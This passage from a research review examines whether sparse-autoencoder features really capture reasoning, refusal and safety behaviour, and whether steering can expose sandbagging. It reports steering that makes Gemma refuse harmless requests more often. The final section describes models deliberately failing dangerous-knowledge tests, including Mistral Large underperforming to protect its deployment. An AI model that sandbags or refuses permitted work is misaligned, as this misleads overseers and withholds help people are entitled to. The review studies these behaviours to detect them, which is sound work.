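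The feature almost tripled the GSM8K score, and adding the word gave scores within half a point of the feature's on all four tests. In the 9B model, another feature raised the GSM8K score from 22.3% to 49.1%, and adding the word "to" raised it to 48.7%. Adding "First" raised it further, to 53.9%, but lowered the scores on the other three tests. These are single runs, so the small differences mean little, but the large gains are unlikely to be noise.

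Xie concludes that a trigger word may already bring out as much of the model's reasoning ability as steering does. The model has some ability to solve these problems step by step but little tendency to start, and the feature changes that tendency. Calling it a "reasoning feature" would credit it with the arithmetic and planning that the model does afterwards, mostly at tokens where the steering has nearly faded.

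Equal scores don't prove that the word and the feature work in the same way, since they could help on different questions. Comparing the answers question by question would show whether they do. The feature is also active after eight worked examples without any steering, so researchers could remove it there to test whether the model relies on it. If the score fell from 27% towards 6%, the model would be relying on the feature to get started. If the score stayed at 27%, the feature would be one of several ways to prompt the same behaviour.

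### Criteria for a genuine reasoning feature

Instead of asking whether a feature helps, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, ask whether its activity follows reasoning or only reasoning-like language. They set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature:

- It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning, and much less active on other text.
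- It stays inactive on text that contains phrases such as "therefore" or "let us consider" but no reasoning.
- It stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in other words and another style.

Most studies show only that a "reasoning feature" activates more on reasoning traces than on other texts. A feature that detects the word "wait" would easily meet this standard, because the word is much more common in reasoning traces.

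Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect such features. They model the activation on a reasoning text as a fixed cue plus a part that varies from one text to the next:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ represents the cue, such as a recurring word, and is the same in every text. The vector $g$ represents everything that differs between pieces of reasoning. It is random, has an average squared length of 1 and is spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. The dictionary is ideal, with one feature for each direction. The encoding minimises the usual SAE loss, whose sparsity penalty has weight $\lambda$.

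For such a dictionary, the best encoding takes $\lambda/2$ off the size of every component and sets to zero any that was smaller than that. The cue therefore gets the value

$$z_1 = \max(a - \lambda/2,\ 0)$$

however many other directions there are. The varied part has a fixed total size, so with more directions each component gets smaller, and more of them fall below the threshold. The theorem limits how much of its squared length survives on average:

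$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=2}^{k} z_i^2\Big] \le b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

When $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8, which preserves 64% of its squared length. At most 48% of the varied part survives if it has 25 directions, about 5% if it has 100, and less than 0.01% if it has 400. Although the two parts started equally large, an SAE would describe the text almost entirely by its cue.

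Ma and colleagues present this as motivation, since the model simplifies both reasoning and SAE training. Its main assumption is that pieces of reasoning have nothing in common except the cue. If a language model had a stable internal state for, say, "checking the previous step", that state would also be a fixed direction, and the penalty would preserve it as well as it preserves the word "wait". The theorem therefore explains why an SAE would miss reasoning that shares only a cue, but experiments are needed to show whether real reasoning is like that.

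### Inserting a few words

The experiments cover 22 configurations, each a combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each feature, Ma and colleagues took its highest activation in short chunks of reasoning text and of general web text, and measured the gap with Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

where $s$ is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups. The 100 features with the largest $d$ became the candidates in each configuration.

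To test the second criterion, they inserted the tokens on which each candidate was most active into web text. They tried several methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, or inserting them in short phrases with the words that usually precede them. They then computed $d$ again between the altered and original text, and classified each feature by its strongest response.

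Depending on the configuration, between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded, including weak responses with a $d$ as low as 0.2. If activations follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.2 means that 58% of the altered texts activate the feature more than the average original does, compared with 50% for no effect. In the 14 configurations with Gemma 3 and the distilled DeepSeek model, between 23% and 66% of the candidates had a large response, with a $d$ of at least 0.8. Choosing the strongest of several insertion methods also raises these figures somewhat. Still, a few words out of context are enough to strongly activate a substantial share of the candidates.

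One could object that reading "let us consider", even in the middle of a web page, may lead a model to prepare for reasoning, and that a feature could respond to this preparation rather than just to the words. This is somewhat plausible for phrases at the start of a text, but less so for three words scattered through it.

### The search for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues then used a more flexible test on up to 20 of the remaining candidates from each of the same 14 configurations, 248 in all. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, the texts and tokens that activated each feature. Gemini proposed what the feature might detect and wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text that fitted the proposed pattern but contained no reasoning. It counted if it activated the feature to more than half of the highest level on the original reasoning samples. The second was a paraphrase of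 a reasoning sample, which counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that level. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop after finding three counterexamples of each kind.

None of the 248 features passed. Gemini classified 236 of them with high confidence as confounds. Many responded to phrases that open an explanation, such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out", and others to formal phrases like "The problem asks". These features were active when such phrases appeared without reasoning and inactive when the reasoning used other words.

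Forty of the 248 features came from the SAE that Galichin and colleagues trained. Ma and colleagues chose them by Cohen's $d$ instead of ReasonScore, so the 40 might not include any of the 46 features from the Galichin study. The result makes the labels of those 46 less credible, but it isn't a direct test of them.

All 248 features might also have failed because the test is very demanding. A few counterexamples are enough to fail a feature, and Gemini could revise its counterexamples after seeing the activations. Few features of any kind may pass, since even features with undisputed topics are less reliable at low activations. Running the same search on those features would show how often the test rejects features in general. The 5% paraphrase threshold makes this less worrying, because a feature whose activation nearly vanishes when the wording changes is a poor indicator of reasoning by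 any standard.

Ma and colleagues call their definition "intentionally strict" and limit their conclusion to single features chosen by how active they are. Reasoning could still be spread over many features, or a feature could respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning. The result also depends on Gemini's judgement of which texts contain reasoning, because Gemini both wrote the counterexamples and gave the final verdict.

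The tests also measure only what activates a feature while the model reads a text, not how the feature affects the output. A feature that responds to "Let's break down" could still be necessary for the model to solve a problem, if the model uses that phrase to organise its work. So the results are strong evidence against labelling these features "reasoning", but they don't show whether the model relies on them.

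### Steering through a long answer

A small steering test in the same paper used the three highest-ranked features from one layer of Gemma 3 12B, with the same formula and strength as in the experiments on the distilled DeepSeek model. The unsteered model solved 8 of 30 AIME problems (26.7%). Steered with each of the three features separately, it solved 6 (20.0%), 3 (10.0%) and 8 (26.7%).

Ma and colleagues describe the changes as minimal or negative, but on GPQA steering lowered the score substantially, from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% or 33.3% depending on the feature. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the two lowest results suggest that steering often prevented the model from giving a usable answer. The test is therefore weak evidence for or against reasoning. It mostly shows that this steering strength was too high for at least two of the features.

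CorrSteer also did poorly on multi-step mathematics. On GSM8K, Gemma 2 2B scored 54.44% without steering, and every variant lowered the average:

| Method | GSM8K (%) | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 54.44 | 0.35 |
| CorrSteer-S (one feature) | 53.63 | 0.72 |
| CorrSteer-P (pruned set) | 53.10 | 0.74 |
| CorrSteer-A (one feature per layer) | 40.34 | 24.43 |

The standard deviation for CorrSteer-A is so large that the average doesn't represent a typical run. Two runs close to the unsteered score and one near 12% would produce almost exactly these figures, so the method probably had little effect in two runs and severely harmed the model's performance in the third. All three variants chose features that correlate with right answers on GSM8K, so the result clearly shows that features can predict success without causing it when amplified.

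Cho and colleagues explain that "multi-step reasoning requires different steering at different steps", while CorrSteer adds the same vector at every step. They suggest varying the coefficient by position, since the relevant features may be active only at a few decisive steps. Their later method, which uses reinforcement learning to choose a feature for each token, gained about one point on GSM8K. Choosing features this way seems to avoid the damage but has not yet brought much improvement.

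Part of the pattern may arise simply because pushing the model for hundreds of tokens does harm, whatever step it is on. In Xie's experiments on GSM8K, a coefficient that shrank after a few tokens worked where a constant one failed, although the feature was the same. The unsteered 2B models also differed. Xie's scored 5.8%, while the one in the CorrSteer experiments scored 54%, presumably because the latter was the chat version, which writes out its steps without being asked. A feature that gets a model to start working step by step helps little if the model already does so.

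### Swapping an intermediate fact

From a general "reasoning" label, we can predict only vaguely that amplifying the feature should make the model reason more or better. Features for the *content* of a step allow much more specific predictions. The best-known example is from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Anthropic researchers applied a method called circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Circuit tracing uses a relative of the SAE to imitate what parts of the network compute, then estimates how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the answer.

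The prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The answer, Austin, requires an intermediate fact that the prompt doesn't mention, that Dallas is in Texas. The researchers found that a group of Texas-related features was active before the model answered. When they suppressed these features and activated California-related ones from a similar prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

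This is better evidence of reliance than a rise in a benchmark score. The Texas features were already active before anyone intervened, and replacing them led to a specific answer that the researchers could predict. General damage to the model might stop it from saying "Austin", but would rarely make it name the capital of California. A change in format, length or confidence could not explain the new answer either. The rest of the computation evidently took the replacement as its input and found that state's capital.

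The swap also avoids the problem with trigger words. Adding "Since" to a prompt can make a model more likely to work through a question, but it doesn't specify which state to consider.

But the conclusion is also narrower. The experiment shows that Haiku used a representation of Texas to answer this question, which falls far short of showing a general ability to reason in steps. Circuit tracing works on one prompt at a time, and the Anthropic researchers report that it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also grouped the features by hand. Some of the other swaps, to places that aren't US states, needed a stronger push, so it's again unclear whether the features would have the same effect at their natural strength. Haiku also seems to have had a more direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the one through Texas, so the swap doesn't show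 how much the normal answer depends on each.

A model solving a GSM8K problem writes down its intermediate results and can reread them, which makes the role of its features harder to test. Changing the features for a number after the model has written it may have no effect, because the number is still in the text. Researchers would have to change the features just before the model writes the result, or wherever it rereads it, and check whether the later steps follow from the new value. If changing the features from 12 apples to 15 at one step made the model compute the correct total for 15, the features at that step would be carrying part of the calculation.

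## What do refusal and other safety features show about safe behaviour?

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet that relate to several kinds of harm. Some are active on security flaws and backdoors in code, and others on open or subtle bias, lying, power-seeking, sycophancy, or dangerous material such as the production of biological weapons. Manipulating the features for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and bias changed what the model wrote. Someone might therefore use such features to judge whether a model is safe, counting deception features against it and refusal features in its favour.

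Templeton and colleagues caution against reading much into the "mere existence" of safety features. A model that never helps anyone build a weapon still has to recognise requests for one, so we would expect both safe and unsafe models to have weapons features. A feature's activity also doesn't show what the model is doing with the concept. Some features are active on both insecure code and abstract discussions of security, so the same feature could be active while the model writes insecure code, points out a flaw or explains what a flaw is.

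*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, adds that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because the feature mostly activates on other things. A monitor that flagged any activation of a "deception" feature could therefore raise mostly false alarms.

### Making a model refuse more often

CorrSteer's largest gains were on HarmBench, the set of harmful requests. Cho and colleagues used 108 of the requests to select features and counted refusals on 280 others. The table gives the percentage refused, averaged over five runs for Gemma.

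| Model | Unsteered | CorrSteer-S (one feature) | CorrSteer-P (pruned set) | CorrSteer-A (one per layer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.6 | 46.6 | 66.1 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 15.7 | 17.9 |

CorrSteer-A's gain on Gemma is too large to be noise, although the standard deviation between runs was 8.8 points (20.2 for CorrSteer-P). For Llama, 17.9% is 50 refusals, up from two without steering. This version of Llama has had no safety training, so steering produced refusals in a model that otherwise hardly ever refuses.

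In one example, about stealing enriched uranium, the unsteered Llama gave details of the facility, while the steered one replied that it didn't know because it wasn't a nuclear physicist. Cho and colleagues call this "genuine refusal". The steered answer is safer, but the reason it gives is ignorance, and a model can give that reason more often without having become better at recognising danger. Their example from Gemma is more convincing, because the steered model declined to write code for disguising an attack on a database and explained that the code would help attackers.

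The selected Gemma features include some with apt labels, but those aren't the ones with the highest correlations:

| Layer | Label (shortened) | Correlation with refusal | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | semicolons | 0.69 | 5.2 |
| 6 | forms of the verb "to be" | 0.74 | 7.3 |
| 7 | legal terms and the rejection of arguments in court | 0.78 | 5.0 |
| 12 | providing assistance and support | 0.74 | 5.3 |
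| 15 | moral judgments about exploitation and human rights | 0.74 | 23.8 |
| 22 | food and culinary experiences | 0.75 | 19.0 |
| 25 | negative sentiments or refusals | 0.71 | 57.4 |

The food feature predicts refusal slightly better than the refusal feature, and the semicolon feature is almost as good. The labels are probably a poor guide to how Gemma decides to refuse, since they would imply that food plays a part in the decision.

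### Why refusal features correlate with refusals

These correlations are partly circular because CorrSteer measures the features in the same answer that the classifier evaluates, and features for the wording of refusals will be active in most refusals.

Wording alone can produce correlations as high as the ones in the table. Suppose a share $p$ of all answers are refusals, and a feature is active only on a phrase that appears in a share $a$ of the refusals and a share $b$ of the other answers. If the feature is equally strong whenever the phrase appears, its correlation with refusal is

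$$r = (a-b)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m(1-m)}}, \qquad m = pa + (1-p)b$$

where $m$ is the share of all answers that contain the phrase. Gemma refuses 46.6% of the requests. If 85% of its refusals contain something like "I am not able to", and 10% of its other answers do, then $r$ is 0.75. Only two of the 25 features on Gemma's list have a higher correlation, so a feature could earn a place there just by detecting a stock phrase.

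The CorrSteer-S results fit this explanation. CorrSteer-S steers with only the most correlated feature, which in the published list is the one about rejecting arguments in court, and the refusal rate stayed at 46.6%. We would expect this if the feature follows the decision instead of contributing to it. But a single feature in an early layer, with a coefficient of only 5, may also be too weak to change much.

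Steering with the full set of features does cause refusals, so the circularity affects only the explanation of the gain. If the features only produce the opening words of a refusal, which the model then completes, the model would refuse more often without judging the request any differently.

Llama's list is probably based on a handful of answers at most. Llama refuses only 0.7% of the test requests, so one would expect about one refusal among the 108 used for selection. The list seems more relevant to safe behaviour, with labels such as moral outrage, strong statements against violence and discrimination, and moral and ethical dilemmas, but the labels may only describe what those few answers were about. Other labels are about family relationships and memorials, climate impact, and support for teachers.

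A selection method could avoid the circularity by reading the features at the last token of the request, before the model begins its answer. A feature that predicts refusal at that point can't be responding to the answer's wording. It might still respond to an alarming topic, so the requests should come in pairs that share alarming words but differ in whether they are harmful. Che and Li raised refusals by 29 points by setting a refusal direction to a natural value, which gives some reason to expect that such a search would find something.

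### Telling harmful requests from harmless ones

A model that refused every request would score 100% on HarmBench. Cho and colleagues therefore used XSTest to check whether steering had made Gemma refuse indiscriminately. XSTest has 146 harmful requests and 169 harmless ones, many of which sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a computer process. The researchers write that steering preserves Gemma's ability to tell the two apart and that over-refusal "remains low", but the rate they give, 2.37%, is for the unsteered model.

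Their own test of different steering strengths contradicts the claim. In one run, they multiplied all the coefficients by the same factor and measured refusals of harmful requests on HarmBench and of harmless ones on XSTest:

| Steering strength | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | $d'$ | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 52.2 |
| 0.5 | 54.6 | 9.5 | 1.4 | 52.3 |
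| 1 (normal) | 60.4 | 21.9 | 1.0 | 52.0 |
| 1.5 | 60.4 | 36.7 | 0.6 | 51.4 |

Steering at normal strength raised refusals of harmful requests by 14 percentage points and refusals of harmless ones by almost 20. The unsteered model had answered 150 of the harmful requests, and steering turned a net 39 of those answers (26%) into refusals. It had also answered 165 harmless requests, and 33 of those (20%) became refusals. The gap between 26% and 20% is small enough to be chance. Steering at half strength was more selective, turning 15% of the harmful requests the model used to answer and 7% of the harmless ones into refusals.

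The $d'$ column, which is not in the paper, applies a standard measure from signal detection theory. It assumes that each request produces some internal reading of how dangerous it is, that the readings for harmful and harmless requests form two bell curves of equal width, and that the model refuses when the reading passes a threshold. If $H$ is the share of harmful requests refused, $F$ the share of harmless ones refused, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations,

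$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

$d'$ is the distance between the centres of the two curves. A model that becomes more cautious but judges requests just as well has a lower threshold for refusing, so it refuses more harmful and harmless requests while $d'$ stays the same. With $d'$ fixed at 1.9, a model that refused 60.4% of harmful requests would refuse about 5% of harmless ones. The steered model refused 22% of harmless requests, so steering seems to have made its decisions less accurate as well as more cautious.

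The exact values of $d'$ aren't very reliable, because the harmful and harmless requests come from different benchmarks, the initial 2.4% is just four requests, and this is a single run. The refusal rate also rose less in this run than average, since the mean over five runs was 73.8%. If more steering generally leads to more refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, over-refusal was probably worse in the other runs.

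Cho and colleagues conclude from this test that the gains reflect "targeted safety improvement, not indiscriminate refusal". They call normal strength Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other setting they tried was better on one measure without being worse on another. But half strength and no steering are also Pareto-optimal, so this is no reason to prefer normal strength.

In the main results, CorrSteer-A raised Gemma's overall XSTest score slightly, from 86.4% without steering to 87.0%. But an overall score can hide a rise in over-refusal, because a model that refuses more often gains points on harmful prompts while losing them on harmless ones. A model that never refused would score 54%, and one that always refused would score 46%.

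The main XSTest results may also not use the HarmBench features at all. Steering turned 17 correct XSTest answers wrong in an average run, but the strength test implies at least 33 at normal strength, even counting only harmless requests. For Llama, Cho and colleagues list a separate set of features that correlate with success on XSTest, with labels such as marine life and aviation. The main XSTest scores most likely come from features selected for XSTest. If so, they don't show how features selected for refusing harmful requests affect responses to harmless ones, and the strength test is the only evidence about that.

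### Costs outside safety

One reassuring result in the strength test was Gemma's MMLU score, which stayed within a point of its original value at every strength in the table. The refusal features therefore hardly affected Gemma's answers to exam questions.

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues found that amplifying SAE features that mediate refusal made their model more robust against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The model resisted both single-prompt attacks and attacks spread over several turns of conversation better. But its scores fell on several benchmarks, even for safe questions with no apparent connection to refusal. They suggest that refusal features may be "more deeply entangled with general language model capabilities" than researchers had thought.

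The difference from CorrSteer may come from the tests. An MMLU answer is a single letter, so steering has little chance to damage it. On longer tasks such as GSM8K, even features selected for the task tended to lower Gemma's score. The models, features and steering strengths also differ.

One possible explanation for the losses is entanglement, meaning that the model uses the same feature to refuse and to solve problems, so changing the feature affects both. But the steered model might also have refused some benchmark questions that it was still able to answer, or the edit might have been large enough to disrupt the model whatever its direction. Counting refusals among the new errors would test the first alternative, and steering with random features of matched size and activity would test the second. The losses support entanglement only to the extent that they exceed what these two alternatives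 can explain.

Anthropic researchers studied side effects more directly in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). Their earlier work had used examples such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature to argue that steering changes outputs in intuitive ways, and they tested whether this held for a practical purpose. They steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social biases and measured how its biases changed. Some features had off-target effects, changing outputs in areas their labels don't cover. But a neutrality feature reduced bias on nine social dimensions without harming the quality of the text. O'Brien and colleagues summarise the study as finding that steering reduced biases but also lowered performance somewhat.

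One of the 29 features has the label "gender bias awareness". In an example from the study's appendix, Claude had to continue a sentence about asking a nurse a question, and without steering it suggested versions with both "she" and "he". Texts that discuss gender bias warn against stereotypes but also repeat them, so amplifying the feature could push the model towards stereotypes or away from them. Many safety labels are ambiguous in this way. A feature for "discussions of dangerous chemicals" might be active in safety leaflets as well as in recipes, and only an experiment can show which kind of text it promotes.

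### What preference training amplifies

Most chat models get much of their behaviour from preference training, in which people or other models compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, wanted to find out which features this kind of training would use. They left the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B unchanged and trained a small network, called an adapter, to steer SAE features at one layer. For each token, the adapter computes

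$$v = \mathrm{sign}(u)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(|u| - \tau), \qquad u = W_a x + b_a$$

where $x$ is the residual stream and each entry of $v$ says how far to raise or lower one feature. The threshold $\tau$ sets small changes to zero, so the adapter changes only a limited number of features at a time (95 on average in the 2B model and 58 in the 9B model).

The training data consist of questions, each with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. Apart from a penalty that limits the amount of steering, the adapter learns to reduce the loss

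$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $\pi$ is the probability the steered model gives to an answer, and $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens. The loss is small when the preferred answer is more probable per token than the rejected one by a large enough margin, which $\gamma$ sets.

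A language model then sorted the SAE features by their labels. *Alignment features* concern topics such as ethics, safety and honesty, while *style features* concern elements such as formatting, lists and punctuation. Among the features the adapter chose, the share of alignment features was 44% smaller than among normally active features in the 2B model and 54% smaller in the 9B model. The share of style features was 155% and 256% larger, respectively. The features the adapter amplified most in the 2B model include ones for punctuation in code, the beginnings of paragraphs, and dashes.

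Ferrao and colleagues also switched off the adapter's changes to one group of features at a time and measured the loss again:

| Condition | Loss, 2B | Loss, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full steering | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Without changes to alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Without changes to style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Without either | 5.45 | 4.10 |

In the 2B model, steering lowered the loss by 4.41. Removing the changes to style features eliminates 58% of that improvement, while removing the changes to alignment features eliminates 1%. In the 9B model, the figures are 21% and 6%. Ferrao and colleagues call this *style-hacking* because the adapter satisfies the training objective through presentation instead of content. The name fits the 2B model better, because more than half of the improvement in the 9B model remains when the changes to both groups are removed,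 and this remainder must come from features in neither group.

These removals are a good test of what the adapter relies on, but they don't show what Gemma relies on to behave honestly or safely, because its own alignment features stay at their normal activity throughout. Gemma had already been through safety training, so there may have been little to gain from changing those features.

The adapter also damaged the models badly. A judge preferred the 9B model's answers to a reference model's 34.7% of the time without steering and 0.2% with it, and the GSM8K score fell from 75.7% to zero. The training loss doesn't prevent this because it depends only on the probability the model assigns to existing answers, not on the text the model writes. When Ferrao and colleagues trained new adapters that couldn't change style features, the preference rate rose slightly, to 5.6%. Scores on TruthfulQA,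 a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, were higher than with the standard adapters, by 4.0 points in the 2B model and 0.7 in the 9B model.

The sorting of features is another weak point. Its agreement with human judgments was between 0.45 and 0.76, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The alignment category is also probably very broad, because it included 23% of the features active in the unmodified 2B model, which seems a lot for ethics, safety and honesty in answers to general questions. However, misclassified features would blur the difference between the groups, and are unlikely to have created one as large as that in the 2B model.

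### Safety steering without safety words

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, approached the labels from the other side, by first choosing features for their effect and then looking at what activates them. The method compares harmful and harmless answers to harmful requests. If a feature is active in a share $p_A$ of the harmful material and $p_B$ of the harmless material, and $m$ is the average of the two, the feature's Jensen–Shannon divergence is

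$$j = H(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_A) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_B), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

$j$ is 0 if the feature is equally common in the harmful and harmless material, and 1 if it is always active in one and never in the other. A feature active in 20% of the harmful material and 60% of the harmless material has a $j$ of about 0.12.

Morise adds up the divergences over all features and finds the directions that, added in a small amount, would do most to move the total away from harmful answers and towards harmless ones. A simpler method would steer with the features that have the highest $j$, but the directions in an SAE overlap, so adding one changes the readings of many others. A feature can therefore be useful for steering even if it is about as common in harmful answers as in harmless ones, as were several of the features Morise selected.

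Morise then read the texts that activated the ten most influential features. Four respond to dangerous content or to phrases that signal compliance or refusal, such as "I cannot provide a". The other six respond mostly to phrases that manage the conversation, such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing". A language model rated the safety of answers to jailbreak prompts, and steering with ten features improved the ratings more than the other steering methods in the comparison did. There was little room for improvement, since nearly all ratings were above 4 out of 5 even without steering.

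Morise suggests that the six features adjust the context of the conversation and don't express safety by themselves. They may also reflect how chat models tend to phrase a polite refusal, which would make them style features in Ferrao and colleagues' sense. Steering with the four safety-labelled features and the other six separately would show whether the six contribute anything. If they do, a researcher who looked only for safety labels would miss more than half of the features that make this intervention work.

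### Counting safety features

The number of safety-labelled features found in a model depends heavily on the dictionary used. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Many features in the larger ones were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Without the dead features, the three dictionaries have roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million features. If the same share of each concerned deception, the largest dictionary would have more than ten times as many deception features as the smallest, for the same model.

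Comparisons between models have the same problem. Ferrao and colleagues counted 11,143 alignment features in the 2B Gemma model and only 2,920 in the 9B one, but the dictionary they used for the larger model was apparently about a quarter of the size, with feature numbers up to about 16,000 instead of 65,000. The lower count therefore doesn't show that the larger model gives less weight to ethics.

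A well-tested deception feature shows that the model distinguishes deception from other subjects, at least in some texts. This gives researchers a place to start investigating and possibly a signal to monitor. Failing to find such a feature shows less, because the SAE may have missed it or split it among other features.

Counting safety features can't show whether they affect the model's behaviour. To test this for refusal, researchers could find the features whose values differ between matched harmful and harmless requests, then give each harmless request the values from its harmful counterpart. If this made the model refuse, and an equally large change to other features did not, the features would carry some of the information the model uses to decide whether to refuse. To judge whether it decides well, researchers would still need to measure how often it refuses each kind of request without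 steering.

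## Can steering show that a model is hiding an ability or a motive?

Unlike a refusal, a hidden ability or motive may not be visible in a model's text. A model might deliberately fail a test of dangerous knowledge, which researchers call *sandbagging*, or behave well only because it has noticed that it is being tested. Steering looks like a way to detect both. If suppressing a feature labelled "deception" raises the model's score, the model seems to have been concealing an ability. If suppressing a feature labelled "being tested" makes it behave worse, it seems to have been behaving well because it thought it was being tested.

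Adding the same vector on every question can't give a model hundreds of answers it doesn't know. So if steering raises the score a lot, and the rise isn't due to formatting or guessing, the model already had the ability, whatever the feature's label. The rise doesn't show that the model was using this feature to hide the ability, because many other edits might disrupt the hiding just as well. It also doesn't show why the model was hiding the ability.

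### Fifteen features in a model told to fail

The forum post *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* reports a small experiment on Llama 3.3 70B. With a normal prompt, the model got 58.6% of 1,000 WMDP questions right. A second prompt warned the model that it would be shut down if it seemed too competent and told it to get as many answers wrong as possible. The model's score fell to 15.6%.

The researchers kept this second prompt and steered with 15 features, one at a time, at two positive and two negative strengths. The features came from the SAE that Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* describes. Five had labels related to deception or testing, including "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage". Another five concerned expertise, accuracy or following instructions. The last five were unrelated to the task, with labels about subjects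 such as pirates, industrial glass and Japanese emoticons. The measure of success was the share of the lost performance that came back:

$$R = \frac{a_{steered} - a_{sandbagging}}{a_{normal} - a_{sandbagging}}$$

The post gives recovery rates, and the accuracies in the last column follow from the formula. Guessing among four options would score 25%.

| Intervention | Group | Recovery (%) | Accuracy (%) |
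|---|---|---|---|
| Adding to the prompt that this is not a test | none | 83.3 | 51.4 |
| Suppressing "random selection probability word problems" | unrelated | 26.3 | 26.9 |
| Suppressing "intentional misrepresentation" | deception or testing | 24.7 | 26.2 |
| Guessing | none | 21.9 | 25.0 |
| Amplifying "Japanese emoticons" | unrelated | 21.8 | 25.0 |

The researchers call the results mixed but conclude that the relevant features did slightly better than unrelated ones. However, the best single result came from an unrelated feature. A feature about random selection is arguably related to how a model picks wrong answers, but it is much harder to argue this for a feature about emoticons.

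None of the steered scores in the table is clearly better than guessing. A model that knows the answers and avoids them scores below 25%, so an edit that only made it choose letters at random would "recover" 21.9% of its performance. The best steered score from 60 combinations of feature and strength is 1.9 points above chance, or about 1.4 standard errors for 1,000 questions. The steering may therefore have stopped the model from avoiding right answers without helping it give them.

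Checking which questions the steered model answers correctly would help to settle this. If steering restored knowledge, the correct answers should be concentrated among the 586 questions that the model gets right with the normal prompt. If the steered model was guessing, it should get about a quarter right in both that group and the other 414.

Telling the model in one sentence that it was in deployment raised its score to 51.4%, so it still had the knowledge. The feature labels also did not closely match the purpose. Two of the five features in the deception and testing group concern testing software and other technical procedures, and a feature for software testing may have nothing to do with a model noticing that it is being tested.

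### Noise also uncovers hidden abilities

The unrelated features matter here because hiding an ability can be fragile. The model has to find the right answer and then take an extra step to avoid giving it. An edit in almost any direction might disrupt that step before it disrupts the knowledge.

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, turned this fragility into a test. They added random noise to a model's weights at about 100 levels of strength and repeated this with five different sets of noise. The improvement ratio is

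$$\phi = \frac{m}{b}$$

where $b$ is the score without noise and $m$ is the best score with it. Noise should hardly ever make a model better if the model is already doing its best.

On multiple-choice tests, the ratio has the same weakness as the recovery rate. The largest ratio was 10.3, for Phi-3 Medium on school science questions, but a model could get that ratio by going from 2.4% to the 25% expected from guessing. The results on GSM8K are more convincing because the model has to work out a number, and a guess would almost never be correct.

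| Model | Why it underperforms | Ratio when doing its best | Ratio when underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | the prompt tells it to | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Mistral 7B | the prompt tells it to | 1.00 | 1.86 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | training hid the ability behind a password | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large | a document gives it a reason to | 1.08 | 1.52 |

Taking the best score from so many attempts raises it somewhat by luck, and luck raises the ratio more when the starting score is low. But luck can hardly explain all of these differences. The most realistic case involved Mistral Large, which was told to perform as well as possible but then came across a developer's note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well at arithmetic. It solved 20 of 30 problems without noise, and two of the noisy versions solved all 30.

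Adding noise doesn't target a labelled feature, so these results show a hidden ability but give no evidence about a "deception" feature. Mistral Large's motive was known because the model wrote in its reasoning that a correct answer might jeopardise its deployment. The two versions that solved every problem wrote nothing similar. Tice and colleagues caution that this is their only case in which the model wasn't instructed or specially trained to underperform, and that sandbagging learned during ordinary training might respond differently to noise.

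If random changes can uncover an ability, a deception feature has to do better than random changes before its label explains anything. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) builds this comparison into its method. It steers with a group of deception features, then with many random groups of the same size from the same dictionary, and compares the effects. A common way to turn such a comparison into a probability is

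$$p = \frac{1 + k}{1 + N}$$

where $N$ is the number of random groups and $k$ is how many of them had at least as strong an effect. With 19 random groups, the deception features would have to beat all of them to reach 5%. In the sandbagging experiment, one of the five unrelated features beat the misrepresentation feature, so $p$ is 2/6, or 33%. Even beating all five would have given only 17%.

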